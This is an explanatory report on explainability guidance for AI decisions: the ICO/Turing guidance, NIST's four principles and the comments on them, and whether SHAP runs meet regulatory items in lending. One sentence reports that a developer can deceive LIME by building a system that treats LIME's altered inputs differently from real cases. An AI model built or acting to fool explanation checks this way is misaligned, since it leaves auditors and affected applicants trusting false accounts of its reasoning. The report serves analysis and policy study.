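$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[PD_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - PD_j(x_{ij}) - PD_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i PD_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}$$

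where the sums run over the cases *i* in the data. If the two effects simply add up, the result is 0. The ICO cautions that nobody has established how large the statistic must be before an interaction matters, and that it takes a lot of computing. It is also a global measure, so the lender would need a different tool to show the interaction in one applicant's case.

In the text of its guidance, the ICO asks organisations whether they have established by "exploration and testing" that tools such as LIME and SHAP will be informative instead of misleading. This question is demanding, but it has no tick-box of its own, and the ICO does not set a minimum level of fidelity or prescribe a test for it.

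### What Annexe 3 says about LIME and SHAP

The ICO's *Annexe 3* describes 11 explanation strategies and the limitations of each. Four can be called feature attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, global variable importance, and a group of methods that trace a neural network's output back to its inputs. The others include surrogate models, counterfactuals and several kinds of plot.

The ICO considers LIME a step in the right direction because it is versatile and has easily usable software, but thinks that many problems remain. The main one is that nobody has settled how to define the neighbourhood around the case being explained, and a small change in its scale can produce a very different explanation.

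For example, a credit model might generally estimate lower risk as income rises, but have learned an odd bump in estimated risk near £40,000.

| Income | £20,000 | £38,000 | £40,000 | £42,000 | £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 12% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 3% |

The applicant earns £40,000. A straight line fitted to the three middle points, with equal weights, rises by 0.5 percentage points for every extra £1,000 of income, so LIME would show that a higher income increases her risk. A line fitted to all five points falls by about 0.2 percentage points per £1,000, so LIME would show the opposite. Both lines describe the model, but on different scales, and the ICO cannot tell the lender which scale is right.

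The ICO also warns that tiny changes to the system being explained can make LIME unreliable. This casts doubt on the idea that a complicated model always behaves simply near a given case. According to the ICO, LIME's creators have largely acknowledged the problems and have proposed an alternative called anchors, which are rules with a stated range of cases to which they apply.

The ICO rates SHAP more highly. It cites the mathematical guarantees behind the Shapley value and says SHAP can give "a more comprehensive picture of relative feature influence" for a single case than any other post-hoc tool. The main practical drawback is that SHAP takes a lot of computing, and the faster approximations are less accurate.

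More seriously, SHAP samples substitute values as if the inputs were independent of each other. Suppose an applicant is 22 and has worked for one year. When the software leaves out her work history, it may substitute that of someone who has worked for 30 years, so the model scores a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience. The training data contained no such person, so the score may be close to arbitrary, but it still goes into the average from which SHAP calculates her attributions. The ICO says that this makes the explanation uncertain and that SHAP, too, can become unreliable after minimal changes to the model. Tree SHAP, a version for tree models, at least partly takes interactions into account.

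The ICO does not treat counterfactuals as a complete explanation either. There may be so many possible changes to a person's application that the few presented look arbitrary. Using counterfactuals also means accepting that the model is opaque, so they do little to expose harmful combinations of inputs within it. The ICO therefore recommends using several tools together. Global variable importance has a different limitation. Several models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different inputs, so measuring which inputs matter to one model does not show which matter to the others the organisation could have used.

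Official guidance included these warnings in 2020, so a British organisation that relied on attribution scores alone could have read about the risks. But the warnings are in an annexe for technical staff, so a manager who read only the checklists would have seen just the general warning about an incomplete picture.

### Tasks 4 to 6: from numbers to reasons

Task 4 is to turn the statistics into reasons that people can understand. The ICO's *Task 4* stresses that most models find correlations, which don't show that an input causes an outcome. Someone therefore has to judge whether each correlation makes sense in the particular case, and "there is no simple technical tool" for this.

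The ICO gives the example of a job candidate who spent several years caring full-time for family. The model rejects the candidate because long periods of unemployment correlate with poor performance at work. An attribution could accurately show that the employment gap was the main factor, but the reviewer still has to ask whether the correlation applies to a carer, and it may well not. In another example, a model predicts a high risk of lung cancer partly because of family history. The doctor knows the patient doesn't smoke, and concludes that family history is a strong factor in this case.

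The ICO calls staff who make decisions with a system's help "implementers", and wants them to pick out the factors they consider legitimate. This works if the implementer also reconsiders the decision. If a job candidate's rejection stands, leaving out an employment gap because it sounds unfair would hide the real reason. American credit rules address this problem by requiring lenders to state a principal reason even when its relevance is unclear. The ICO's tick-boxes for Task 4 ask organisations to justify how they used the statistics in their decision and to put the technical explanation into plain terms. They do not ask organisations to check that the plain version keeps everything important.

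The ICO's *Task 5* tells organisations to train their implementers. The training should cover the basics of machine learning, the limits of the system, and the tendencies to trust a computer's output too much or too little.

*Task 6* is to deliver the explanation. The ICO recommends doing this in layers, so that people see the most relevant types first and can find the rest if they want them. Organisations can give the process-based explanations before they make a decision, but normally have to wait until afterwards to explain its rationale. The ICO also wants them to treat an explanation as the start of a conversation, in which the person can discuss the decision with a competent human being.

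### The cancer diagnosis in Annexe 1

The ICO's *Annexe 1* follows an invented healthcare organisation through all six tasks. The organisation wants to use AI to find cancer in scans, and prioritises explanations of rationale, impact, responsibility, and safety and performance.

The organisation, or its supplier, chooses a neural network, which is good at finding tumours but opaque. The designers add two tools, salience mapping and class activation mapping, that highlight the regions of the scan that indicate a malignant tumour. The patient's explanation then develops as follows:

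1. The network predicts that an area of an MRI scan contains a cancerous growth, and gives a probability.
2. The mapping tools highlight the area for the radiologist.
3. The radiologist passes the prediction and the picture to the oncologist and other doctors, along with information on how well the system performs and how certain it is.
4. The doctors weigh this against the other clinical evidence.
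5. They show the patient the scan with the highlighted area, explain it in language the patient can follow, and say how confident they are in the system's result.

The ICO plans for a clinician to talk to the patient face to face, but does not script what the clinician should say. The patient also gets a printed or emailed supplement. Details about data and fairness come later, on paper or in an app.

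The highlighted scan is easy to understand, and it lets the doctors check whether the network responded to the suspicious tissue or to something irrelevant, such as a mark on the image. But it doesn't show what about the tissue made the network predict cancer. The ICO itself says in Annexe 3 that methods of this kind offer "very little by way of an account of the reasoning or logic" behind a neural network's results. In this example, the doctors have to supply the medical reasons, and they can do so by describing the growth and referring to other tests.

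The example also doesn't complete the Task 3 checklist. The organisation doesn't explain any interactions. It also doesn't provide a counterfactual, presumably because a patient can't change a tumour to get a better result. These omissions are sensible, and they suggest that the ICO and the Institute did not expect every organisation to complete every item. Their choice of medicine to illustrate the whole process is odder, because their own jurors had cared least about explanations there. The doctors do tell the patient how reliable the system is, which is probably what those jurors would have most wanted to know.

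### Workbooks, first responses and the 2025 Act

In July 2021 Hackston, a senior policy officer at the ICO, looked back on the first year of the ICO's work with organisations on the guidance. She cited an estimate that AI could raise the UK's GDP by 10 to 22% by 2030, and argued that this growth would depend on people trusting organisations to use their information fairly.

One response was the explainability statement, a new kind of document. In *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker*, the consultancy Best Practice AI describes how it wrote one with lawyers for a digital healthcare company. The statement explains in non-technical terms why the company uses AI, what data it used and how it manages bias and oversight. Most of this is what the ICO calls process-based explanation, which a company can write without running any attribution tool.

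The Alan Turing Institute turned the guidance into teaching material. David Leslie, an ethics fellow there who had chaired the data scientists' roundtable, wrote workbooks on it with Morgan Briggs. The *Explaining decisions made with AI Workbook* condenses the guidance for public servants and applies it to a case in children's social care. The institute also reused the explanation types in an online course, along with the advice to identify the most significant features and interactions. Leslie attached the full guidance to his comments on NIST's draft principles, so the NIST team had it before they finished the principles.

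The ICO and the Institute based the guidance's implicit right to an explanation partly on Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act later received Royal Assent, on 19 June 2025. It replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

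The ICO (2026) consulted on new guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May. It planned to publish the final version in winter 2026, according to its *Technology* list of guidance in development. That list did not include *Explaining decisions made with AI*, although that guidance was under review. The ICO also planned to work on a code of practice for AI in 2026/27.

A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". For now, a British organisation that wants official advice on explaining a model has to use a text written for the old law, though the Act did not change the limitations of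 LIME and SHAP that the text describes.

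## What did NIST's four principles require of an explanation?

The British guidance told organisations to test whether tools such as LIME and SHAP were informative, but gave them no test. NIST was a natural place to look for one, because its main work is measurement. In August 2020 it proposed four principles for explainable AI, one of which required explanations to be accurate. When it published the final report in September 2021, there was still no settled way to measure an explanation's accuracy.

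In February 2019, an executive order told NIST to plan for technical standards that would promote public trust in AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020). One result was *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), which NIST opened for comment until 15 October.

### The four principles in the draft

- Explanation: the system delivers evidence or reasons for all its outputs.
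- Meaningful: individual users can understand the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation is a true account of how the system arrived at its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, or when it has enough confidence in its output.

The explanation principle requires very little by itself. Phillips and colleagues wrote that it is independent of whether the explanation is "correct, informative, or intelligible". They deliberately chose a broad definition and left the quality of explanations to the other principles.

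Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant mainly because she is using 85% of her card limits. The table shows how well four possible responses to her would meet NIST's principles.

| What the applicant receives | Explanation | Meaningful to her | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refused", and nothing else | No | – | – |
| A printout of the model's thousand decision trees | Yes | No | Yes |
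| "Your income is too low" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You are using 85% of your card limits" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The printout might be meaningful to one of the lender's developers, so whether it meets that principle depends on the reader. The false statement about income is more worrying because it is clear, the applicant would probably accept it, and only the accuracy principle rules it out.

The knowledge limits principle concerns whether a system should have produced an output at all. Phillips and colleagues use the example of software that identifies birds. If someone submits a picture of an apple, the software should reply that it cannot find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurred, it should say so instead of guessing the species. A lender might face the same problem with an applicant who arrived in the country last month, if developers trained its model only on people with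 years of local credit records. Even if the lender could explain her score perfectly, the model should not have produced one.

Feature attribution easily meets the explanation principle, since SHAP returns numbers for any case, including the newcomer's. But SHAP does not establish that the reader understands the numbers or that they reflect the model's process, and it does not warn that the training data included no one like the newcomer.

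The principles can also conflict. "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", an alert from the US National Weather Service, leaves out why forecasters issued it, so by some measures it is not a very accurate explanation. Phillips and colleagues think the brevity is right because many people have to understand the alert and act quickly. They therefore allowed for different measures of accuracy depending on the audience and purpose. Researchers had standard ways to measure the accuracy of a system's decisions but were still developing ways to measure the accuracy of its explanations.

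### How well people explain themselves

NIST also asked whether people meet the four principles when they explain their own decisions, and concluded that they mostly do not. Some participants in the British roundtables had pointed out that people are not always truthful about their reasons. The psychological research that Phillips and colleagues cite suggests that people often give false reasons without knowing it.

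In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask people to choose something, secretly switch it for the alternative and ask them to justify their choice. Many do not notice, and give reasons for a choice they never made. In one of the cited studies, people chose between jams and between teas. People are also inaccurate when they report which facial features they use to recognise someone. Other evidence suggests that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards, which makes their explanations post-hoc in much the same sense as LIME's.

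People do not reliably make their explanations meaningful to others, either. Phillips and colleagues cite research finding that most types of explanation forensic scientists gave to juries were misleading or easy to misunderstand. People do somewhat better on knowledge limits. They are poor at estimating how their ability compares with other people's, but their confidence in a particular answer predicts better than chance whether it is right.

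The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) worried that this comparison would set too high a standard for AI, because if people cannot meet the principles, the systems they design may not either. NIST presented human performance as a point of comparison, not a standard that systems had to meet. The comparison does weaken one common argument for black boxes, that people are black boxes too and society copes. If people's stated reasons are often wrong, equally plausible reasons from an AI system may be wrong too.

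### Five categories that were really purposes

The draft sorted explanations into five categories, according to whether they were meant to:

- inform the person using the system or affected by it;
- help society accept and trust AI;
- help with audits and legal compliance;
- help developers build, debug and maintain the system;
- benefit the system's operator.

Three sets of commenters objected that these five were reasons for wanting an explanation, not kinds of explanation. In *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, Burt and Hall (2020) of bnh.ai, which advises companies on the legal and technical sides of AI, thought a method such as SHAP would fit all five. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the same criticism, as did Omaar and Castro (2020) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

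NIST dropped the categories from the body of the final report, although the abstract still mentions them. Phillips and colleagues instead describe an explanation's purpose and its style, which covers its level of detail, its format and whether the reader can ask questions. Most methods in 2021 were "declarative", meaning they gave one fixed answer. A bank gives a declarative explanation when it prints the same kind of attribution for every applicant. Phillips and colleagues knew of no systems that allowed a two-way interaction, in which the person and the system could question each other. Chatbots have since made such conversations common, but a chatbot's explanation of its own answer still has to meet the accuracy principle.

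### LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM

The draft surveyed three groups of algorithms: self-explainable models, methods that explain a whole model and methods that explain one decision. It included LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method that colours regions of an image according to how much they contributed to a neural network's classification.

NIST surveyed these methods without recommending any. However, a reader looking for something to install would have found several well-known attribution tools listed under explainable AI in a document from the national measurement institute. The draft also introduced SHAP as a global method, although, as Burt and Hall pointed out, the software calculates SHAP values for each decision.

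Rudin's (2020) more basic complaint was that the draft, like most of the literature, assumed that someone would start with a black box and then explain it, and treated interpretable models as "an afterthought". She cited the draft's many mentions of Grad-CAM as evidence, since it gave little space to neural networks that are interpretable by design. She wanted NIST to separate problems that use tables of meaningful variables, such as loan applications, from problems in computer vision. She said that complex black boxes do not help with the tables, and that interpretable neural networks exist for computer vision too and do not lose accuracy.

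The draft had also described her as claiming that deep neural networks are inherently black boxes and that people should avoid black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She replied that she had made no such claim in her papers and supplied a corrected summary.

Rudin asked NIST to warn readers that many people had found LIME's explanations misleading and that it was suitable only for low-stakes decisions. She argued that models which imitate a black box are approximations, not explanations. Her example was COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, found that the approximation depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin considered this reasoning invalid because COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so it need not use the same variables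 as the approximation.

A small invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a tool uses only age, giving 20-year-olds a risk score of 9 and everyone aged 30 or over a score of 3. An analyst has the scores of three defendants and fits this formula:

$$\text{score} = 15 - 0.3 \times \text{age} - 3 \times (\text{1 if in group B, otherwise 0})$$

| Defendant | Tool's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|
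| Age 20, group A | 9 | 9 |
| Age 40, group A | 3 | 3 |
| Age 30, group B | 3 | 3 |

The tool does not use the group, but it appears to favour group B by 3 points because the formula matches every score. The analyst could discover the mistake by submitting a 30-year-old from group A, for whom the formula predicts 6 and the tool gives 3, but an outsider may not be able to submit new cases.

The case shows that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs on the available data and still name the wrong inputs, though it does not settle whether COMPAS is biased. Phillips and colleagues accept the general point in the final report, writing that mimicking a closed-box model's predictions is not sufficient for explanation accuracy. They also describe how a developer can deceive LIME by building a system that treats LIME's altered copies differently from real cases. But they do not add the warning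 Rudin wanted, and they never tell readers not to use LIME for high-stakes decisions. The British guidance had been more cautious about LIME a year earlier.

### Who wanted a measure of accuracy?

More than 50 people and organisations commented on the draft, according to NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They included the credit bureau TransUnion and two firms that already had to give reasons for refusing credit, Bank of America and the machine learning lender Upstart.

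Burt and Hall said major lenders had told them that they needed official guidance on measuring explanation accuracy. Lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation technique only to learn that it was inaccurate, or that regulators would not accept it. The draft had mentioned experiments in which people evaluate explanations, but smaller organisations might struggle to run those. Burt and Hall described three checks from their own practice:

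1. Simulate data in which the real drivers of the model's outputs are known, and see whether the explanation method finds them.
2. Compare the explanations with those from an older, more transparent model of the same problem.
3. Change the data or the model slightly, and see whether the explanations change much.

The last check mattered especially for lenders. Burt and Hall had found that with many methods, a minor change to a model's settings altered every local explanation. An applicant might get different reasons for the same refusal after a routine update. Burt and Hall considered Shapley values more stable, but the ICO had warned that SHAP could also become unreliable after minimal changes.

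They also wrote that plots of variable importance and partial dependence were "quickly becoming a mainstay" of the documents lenders wrote to satisfy SR 11-7. For individual decisions, they thought practitioners probably used ranked or plotted attributions most, and they urged NIST to cover these directly. This was the impression of two consultants, not a survey, but it suggests that attribution was already common before NIST had finished writing about it.

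The technology industry was less eager for a measure. Microsoft (2020) considered universal metrics impractical because situations and audiences vary so much. It proposed broadening the subject to transparency, with the same three parts as in the European guidelines. The trade association ITI (2020) asked NIST to state that nobody should yet use the principles to test or certify products. It argued that the principles could not be quantified and that a certificate could create misplaced confidence. It also suggested calling them "attributes", because policy makers might treat "principles" as final.

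ITI had a commercial interest in avoiding certification, but the draft supports its argument. An auditor can record whether a system produces an explanation, but without an agreed measure of accuracy, a tick beside "explanation accuracy" would mean only that someone thought the explanation was accurate.

### Does accuracy make people trust a system?

Omaar and Castro questioned how much explanation accuracy mattered, at least for trust. They cited a 2019 study in which 327 participants used systems of varying accuracy that detected offensive tweets. In general, people trusted a system more when its decisions were more accurate. Explanations had less obvious effects:

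| System | Accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate | Reduced trust | Reduced trust |
| Moderately accurate | No effect on trust | Reduced trust |

Omaar and Castro suggested that an explanation of a highly accurate system gives people new information that makes them question their understanding of how it works. They asked NIST to add the accuracy of decisions to its list of properties that support trust, and to acknowledge that accurate decisions may matter more than accurate explanations.

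The finding is a problem for anyone who promotes explanations mainly to win acceptance, as the draft partly did. It is less of a problem for someone who needs an explanation to contest a decision. If an explanation shows an applicant that the lender has the wrong card balance, she should trust the result less, and the explanation has been useful. Trust in a tweet filter is also weak evidence of how people would respond to a refusal of credit, which they have more reason to check.

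Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), whose company, Truera, sold tools for explaining models, wanted NIST to require accurate explanations that identify the inputs driving a prediction and separate them from inputs that are merely correlated with them. They said that Shapley values can explain even a black-box model accurately, and that neural networks will often outperform interpretable models. They also thought the line between black-box and interpretable models was less clear than NIST implied, since some supposedly transparent models contain interactions that are hard to understand.

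This was a defence of the approach Rudin criticised, and it came from people with a commercial interest. The technical claim is partly right. In the earlier example with inputs A and B, the Shapley shares of 6 and 4 are exactly correct as averages, but a reader who sees only those shares cannot tell that the inputs interact. The draft's principle required an explanation to describe the model's process, which the shares don't do.

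Datta and colleagues proposed a stricter test that could expose such gaps. Under this test, people who have the explanation should be able to reproduce the model's decision. Someone who had only the two shares could not work out what the model would do if B were missing.

### From the draft to the final report

The final version has a few changes of wording that considerably alter what the principles require.

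| Subject | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Evidence or reasons "for all outputs" | Evidence or reasons for "outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | Understandable to individual users | Understandable to the "intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflects the process for generating the output | Correctly reflects the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process |
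| Knowledge limits | Intended conditions *or* enough confidence | Intended conditions *and* enough confidence |
| Scope | No clear exemption for systems that need no explanation | Only systems "intended or required to be explainable" |
| SHAP | Global method | Local method |
| Risk and evaluation | No separate sections | A section on each |

Google (2020) had asked for the change from outputs to processes. It argued that nobody may be able to explain fully how a deep neural network produced one output, and that a general account of the system could be more useful. It suggested model cards, which Phillips and colleagues mention in the final report as a form of explanation. The Future of Life Institute (2020), which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, also thought explaining outputs was not enough, but it wanted information about where the training data came from. The final definition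 of "process" includes the system's design, its documentation and information about the data used to develop it.

That definition cites the British guidance, *ICO/Turing Institute national UK guidance on AI explainability* (Leslie, 2020), which the draft had not mentioned. Two days after the draft appeared, Leslie emailed NIST to ask whether the omission was an oversight or a choice. Phillips and colleagues summarised the guidance in the final report and adopted its distinction between process-based and outcome-based explanations. Leslie's short email may have had the clearest effect of any comment on the draft.

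The new wording makes the report less dependent on attribution tools, because an organisation can offer documentation instead. It also makes the principles easier to meet. Read literally, the two uses of "and/or" would let a lender satisfy both the explanation and explanation accuracy principles by truthfully describing how it built and tested its model, without explaining why it refused a particular applicant. SR 11-7 had similarly left open whether documenting how a bank trained a model counts as documenting the model's logic.

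NIST granted the exemption that industry groups had sought for systems that need no explanation. Google had given the example of a film recommendation that a user can scroll past. NIST also removed the word "obligates" from the draft's description of the explanation principle, after ITI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to it. The Chamber had also considered it unrealistic to tailor explanations to each individual, and the final principle refers to intended consumers instead.

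Phillips and colleagues adopted Rudin's corrected summary almost word for word and cited one of the newer decision tree methods she had recommended, but they did not make interpretable models the default. They reported the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, followed by her disagreement. Rudin, Burt and Hall had all asked for the established term "interpretable models", but NIST chose "self-interpretable". NIST moved SHAP to the local methods, as Burt and Hall had asked, but the final text still links it to regression problems. Burt and Hall had called this a mistake because SHAP also works for classification.

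In the section on risk, Phillips and colleagues take the two sources of model risk in SR 11-7 and connect error to explanation accuracy and misuse to knowledge limits. An inaccurate explanation is then a risk in itself. For example, an examiner comparing two photographs of faces might reach the wrong conclusion because software highlighted the wrong features. Explanations can also reveal too much. A competitor who collects many of them might be able to work out how a proprietary model operates, even if one alone may be harmless.

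NIST came closest to answering the lenders in its section on evaluation. The section describes ways to test whether an explanation is meaningful, such as asking people to predict the model's output for a new case, which resembles the test Datta and colleagues had proposed. In one study, people predicted a model's outputs better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing more overwhelmed them. Phillips and colleagues also list more than half a dozen studies that each measured explanation accuracy differently, including one that Burt and Hall had recommended. They do not choose between the measures or say what score would be good enough. They leave out the evaluation of knowledge limits because they knew of little work on it.

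A lender reading the final report could therefore learn what to test, but not which test a regulator would accept. NIST also had no power to decide that for bank supervisors or the CFPB.

### Explainability in the AI Risk Management Framework

The law firm Wiley predicted in *Can AI Explain Itself?* (2020) that NIST would build a risk-based framework for AI, as it had for cybersecurity and privacy, and that the framework would include explainability. NIST asked for information on such a framework in July 2021, shortly before it published the final principles.

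A month after publishing the four principles, NIST released its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), which groups properties by how people assess them and places explainability among those that depend on how people perceive a system. It defines explainability as whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability as whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. David Broniatowski, who co-wrote the four principles, had argued in another NIST report that the two are distinct. The taxonomy's definitions are close to the meaningful principle, but they do not mention whether what people understand is accurate.

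NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that design or use AI. The framework named "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and referred readers to the four principles, but it did not use them as headings or requirements. It defined explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, so the definition no longer depended on perception alone. It defined interpretability as the meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose. One of its many desired outcomes is that the organisation has explained, validated and documented its model and interpreted the output in context.

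NIST gives its advice on methods in companion documents. In the framework's online playbook, it suggests explaining systems in several ways, including feature importance, and testing the explanations for fidelity and consistency. In its 2024 profile for generative AI, it lists gradient-based attributions, which estimate how sensitive an output is to each input, alongside counterfactual prompts and other techniques. NIST was suggesting attribution as one option among several, and it linked explanations to testing more directly than it had in 2021.

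The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It proposed no changes to the parts on explainability.

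## Could firms meet these documents with attribution tools, and did they?

A feature attribution could satisfy some items in the four documents of 2011 to 2021 but not others. Imagine a lender whose credit model is a large set of boosted trees. A data scientist there runs SHAP on last year's 10,000 applications. She puts each applicant's attributions on the loan officer's screen, saves a chart that ranks the inputs by the average size of their attributions, files the results, and does nothing more. How many of the items could the lender now record as met?

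### Twelve items

The table shows the results of this test for twelve items. None of the issuing bodies has sorted its items this way, so the verdicts are an interpretation of the wording, and an examiner could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Document | Item | Met by running SHAP and filing the result? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 | Documented design, theory and logic | No | Grounds for expecting the model's relationships to hold |
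| SR 11-7 | Assessment of the choice of variables, with analysis of their impact on outputs | Only with further tests | The assessment |
| SR 11-7 | Sensitivity analysis, where appropriate | Only with further tests | Small changes to inputs, and an expected range for the output |
| ALTAI | Explaining the system's decisions to users | Yes | Nothing |
| ALTAI | Continuously surveying users on whether they understand | Only with further tests | The survey |
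| UK guidance | Explanation of variable importance and interaction effects, global and local | Yes, largely | The interactions, which need an extra calculation |
| UK guidance | Close approximation of the logic behind the system's behaviour | Only with further tests | A measure of fidelity |
| UK guidance | Telling staff and affected people that the tools do not give a full picture | No | The warning |
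| UK guidance | Clarity about who is responsible for validating explainability | No | A name |
| NIST | Explanation | Yes | Nothing |
| NIST | Explanation accuracy | Only with further tests | A measure of accuracy |
| NIST | Knowledge limits | No | A way for the system to decline unsuitable cases |

The totals of three, five and four don't mean much, because a different selection of items would change them. The British tick-box for a visualisation would add another yes, since the SHAP software draws charts, and the one for counterfactual tools would add a no. But the three items that the lender can already record as met all concern whether an explanation exists, and none sets a standard for how good it must be.

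### Items that a SHAP run meets

NIST's explanation principle is the easiest to meet, because Phillips and colleagues covered the quality of explanations under the other principles. Showing attributions on the loan officer's screen is enough to meet it. ALTAI's question about explaining decisions to users is nearly as easy to meet, because the loan officer is the user.

The British item on variable importance asks for more. The individual attributions cover local importance and the ranked chart covers global importance, but ordinary SHAP values hide interactions. An extension of SHAP for tree models can separate them. In the earlier example with inputs A and B, it gives each input half of the joint effect:

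$$\phi_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(20 - 14 - 12 + 10) = 2$$

A's attribution of 6 then becomes 4 of its own plus 2 shared with B, and B's attribution of 4 becomes 2 of its own plus 2 shared with A. A reader can now see that the inputs work together. The lender could therefore meet the whole requirement with one more calculation, at least for a tree model. It is unclear whether anyone would read the results, since twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 10,000 applications would produce 1.9 million interaction figures.

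### Items that need further tests

One of the British tick-boxes in the ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* asks whether the organisation has prioritised a "reliable, accurate and close approximation" of the system's logic. The lender's data scientist might think that SHAP passes automatically, because its attributions always add up to the model's output:

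$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the baseline output and each $\phi_i$ is one input's attribution. The method guarantees this total, so confirming it shows only that the software worked. In the example, shares of 6 and 4 add up to the rise of 10, but shares of 9 and 1 would too.

Phillips and colleagues describe several tests that could provide better evidence. One changes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and compares the change in the output with their attributions. Another adds random noise to the inputs and measures how much the explanation changes. In the example, the first test confirms the ranking of A and B but not the sizes of their attributions. Removing A lowers the output from 20 to 12, a drop of 8, although its attribution is 6. Removing B instead lowers the output by 6, although its attribution is 4. The Shapley values are still correct as averages,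 so the lender would have to decide whether a correct ranking is good enough.

For the SR 11-7 item on variables, the lender has already measured impact but has not assessed it. The Federal Reserve and OCC also expected managers to have a clear plan for using the results of quantitative testing. If a test suggested that a model was unstable, managers were to consider changing it, limiting its use, relying on it less or building another. The agencies expected records of testing during development to include commentary and evaluation, so even an accurate chart doesn't meet these expectations if nobody discusses it.

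Sensitivity analysis differs from SHAP, although both involve changing inputs. SHAP usually replaces an applicant's value with values from other people, which may be very different, while sensitivity analysis changes her own value slightly. Suppose income is the only input to the earlier model with an odd bump near £40,000. If the five incomes in that example form the baseline, the average risk of default is 6.6%, so someone earning £40,000, whose risk is 6%, has an attribution of −0.6 percentage points, and her income appears slightly reassuring. A reviewer who raised it by £2,000 would see her risk go up to 7%, the sort of surprise that sensitivity analysis is meant to find. A plot of many applicants' attributions against their incomes could also reveal the bump, but a ranked chart would not.

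The lender could meet ALTAI's item on understanding by regularly asking its loan officers whether they understand the attributions. This takes little effort, but people can be wrong about what they understand. A loan officer might read a negative attribution as a point against the applicant when it means a lower risk of default, and still report that she finds the screen clear. ALTAI's item requires only these self-reports. Phillips and colleagues distinguish them from tests of performance, in which researchers measure how quickly and accurately people complete a task with the explanation's help.

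### Items that SHAP does not meet

No attribution tool can satisfy SR 11-7's item on theory. A SHAP chart may show that the age of an applicant's oldest account is the third most important input, but not why it should predict default. The developer can use the chart to choose which relationships to look up, but she still has to find research that supports them, and there may be none.

SHAP cannot meet the knowledge limits principle because it explains a score the model has already produced, whereas the principle requires the system to withhold a score it has no good basis for. A lender would need a separate component for this, like the safety cage in the braking system SMIRK.

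The two British items in the "no" group are much less work. The lender can quickly name the person responsible for validating explainability, and add a sentence about the limits of SHAP to its refusal letters. So an item that no attribution can meet isn't necessarily demanding. The sentence about SHAP may be harder to get approved than to write, since the lender's lawyers may not like telling applicants that the explanation is incomplete.

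### Who used explanations inside organisations

Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations to study how explanations were used in practice. They released the paper, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, in September 2019 and presented it at a conference in January 2020. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were a popular way to calculate it. Most organisations that had deployed explanations used them internally. Machine learning engineers looked at attributions to debug a model or check it before release, and the people affected by the model rarely saw them.

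This purpose differs from that of the British and European documents. An attribution is useful to an engineer if it helps her find that a fraud model relies on a field that staff fill in only after they confirm a fraud. It doesn't need to be exact, and she can check it by removing the field and retraining the model. An applicant who receives an attribution with a refusal can't run that check.

Interviews with fifty people cannot establish how common a tool is across an industry, and the researchers were looking for organisations with something to say about explanations. But a year later, a British survey of methods, written with help from staff at the bank NatWest, gave a similar impression. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) listed SHAP among "industry standards". They thought data scientists often used such tools because they did not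 know the alternatives or struggled to tell the methods apart. They called importance scores a first step and cautioned that the scores alone may not be a complete explanation.

### The Bank of England and FCA surveys

The best figures come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which together supervise most of the British financial industry. They have surveyed firms four times. The first three reports were the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), followed by the Bank of England and FCA's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) and *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

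| Report | Firms that responded | Finding on explanation | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 106 | Explainability techniques used in less than half of cases | Individual uses of machine learning |
| October 2022 | 71 | Explainability and interpretability ranked as the highest risk to firms | Firms' ratings |
| November 2024 | 118 | 81% use some explainability method, 72% feature importance and 64% SHAP | Firms that use AI |

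The table's figures of under half and 81% have different units, so they can't be read as a rise. In 2024 a firm counted as a user of SHAP even if it applied the tool to only one of its models. The median large UK bank in that survey had 39 uses of AI. In principle, every firm could use SHAP somewhere while most of their models had no explanation.

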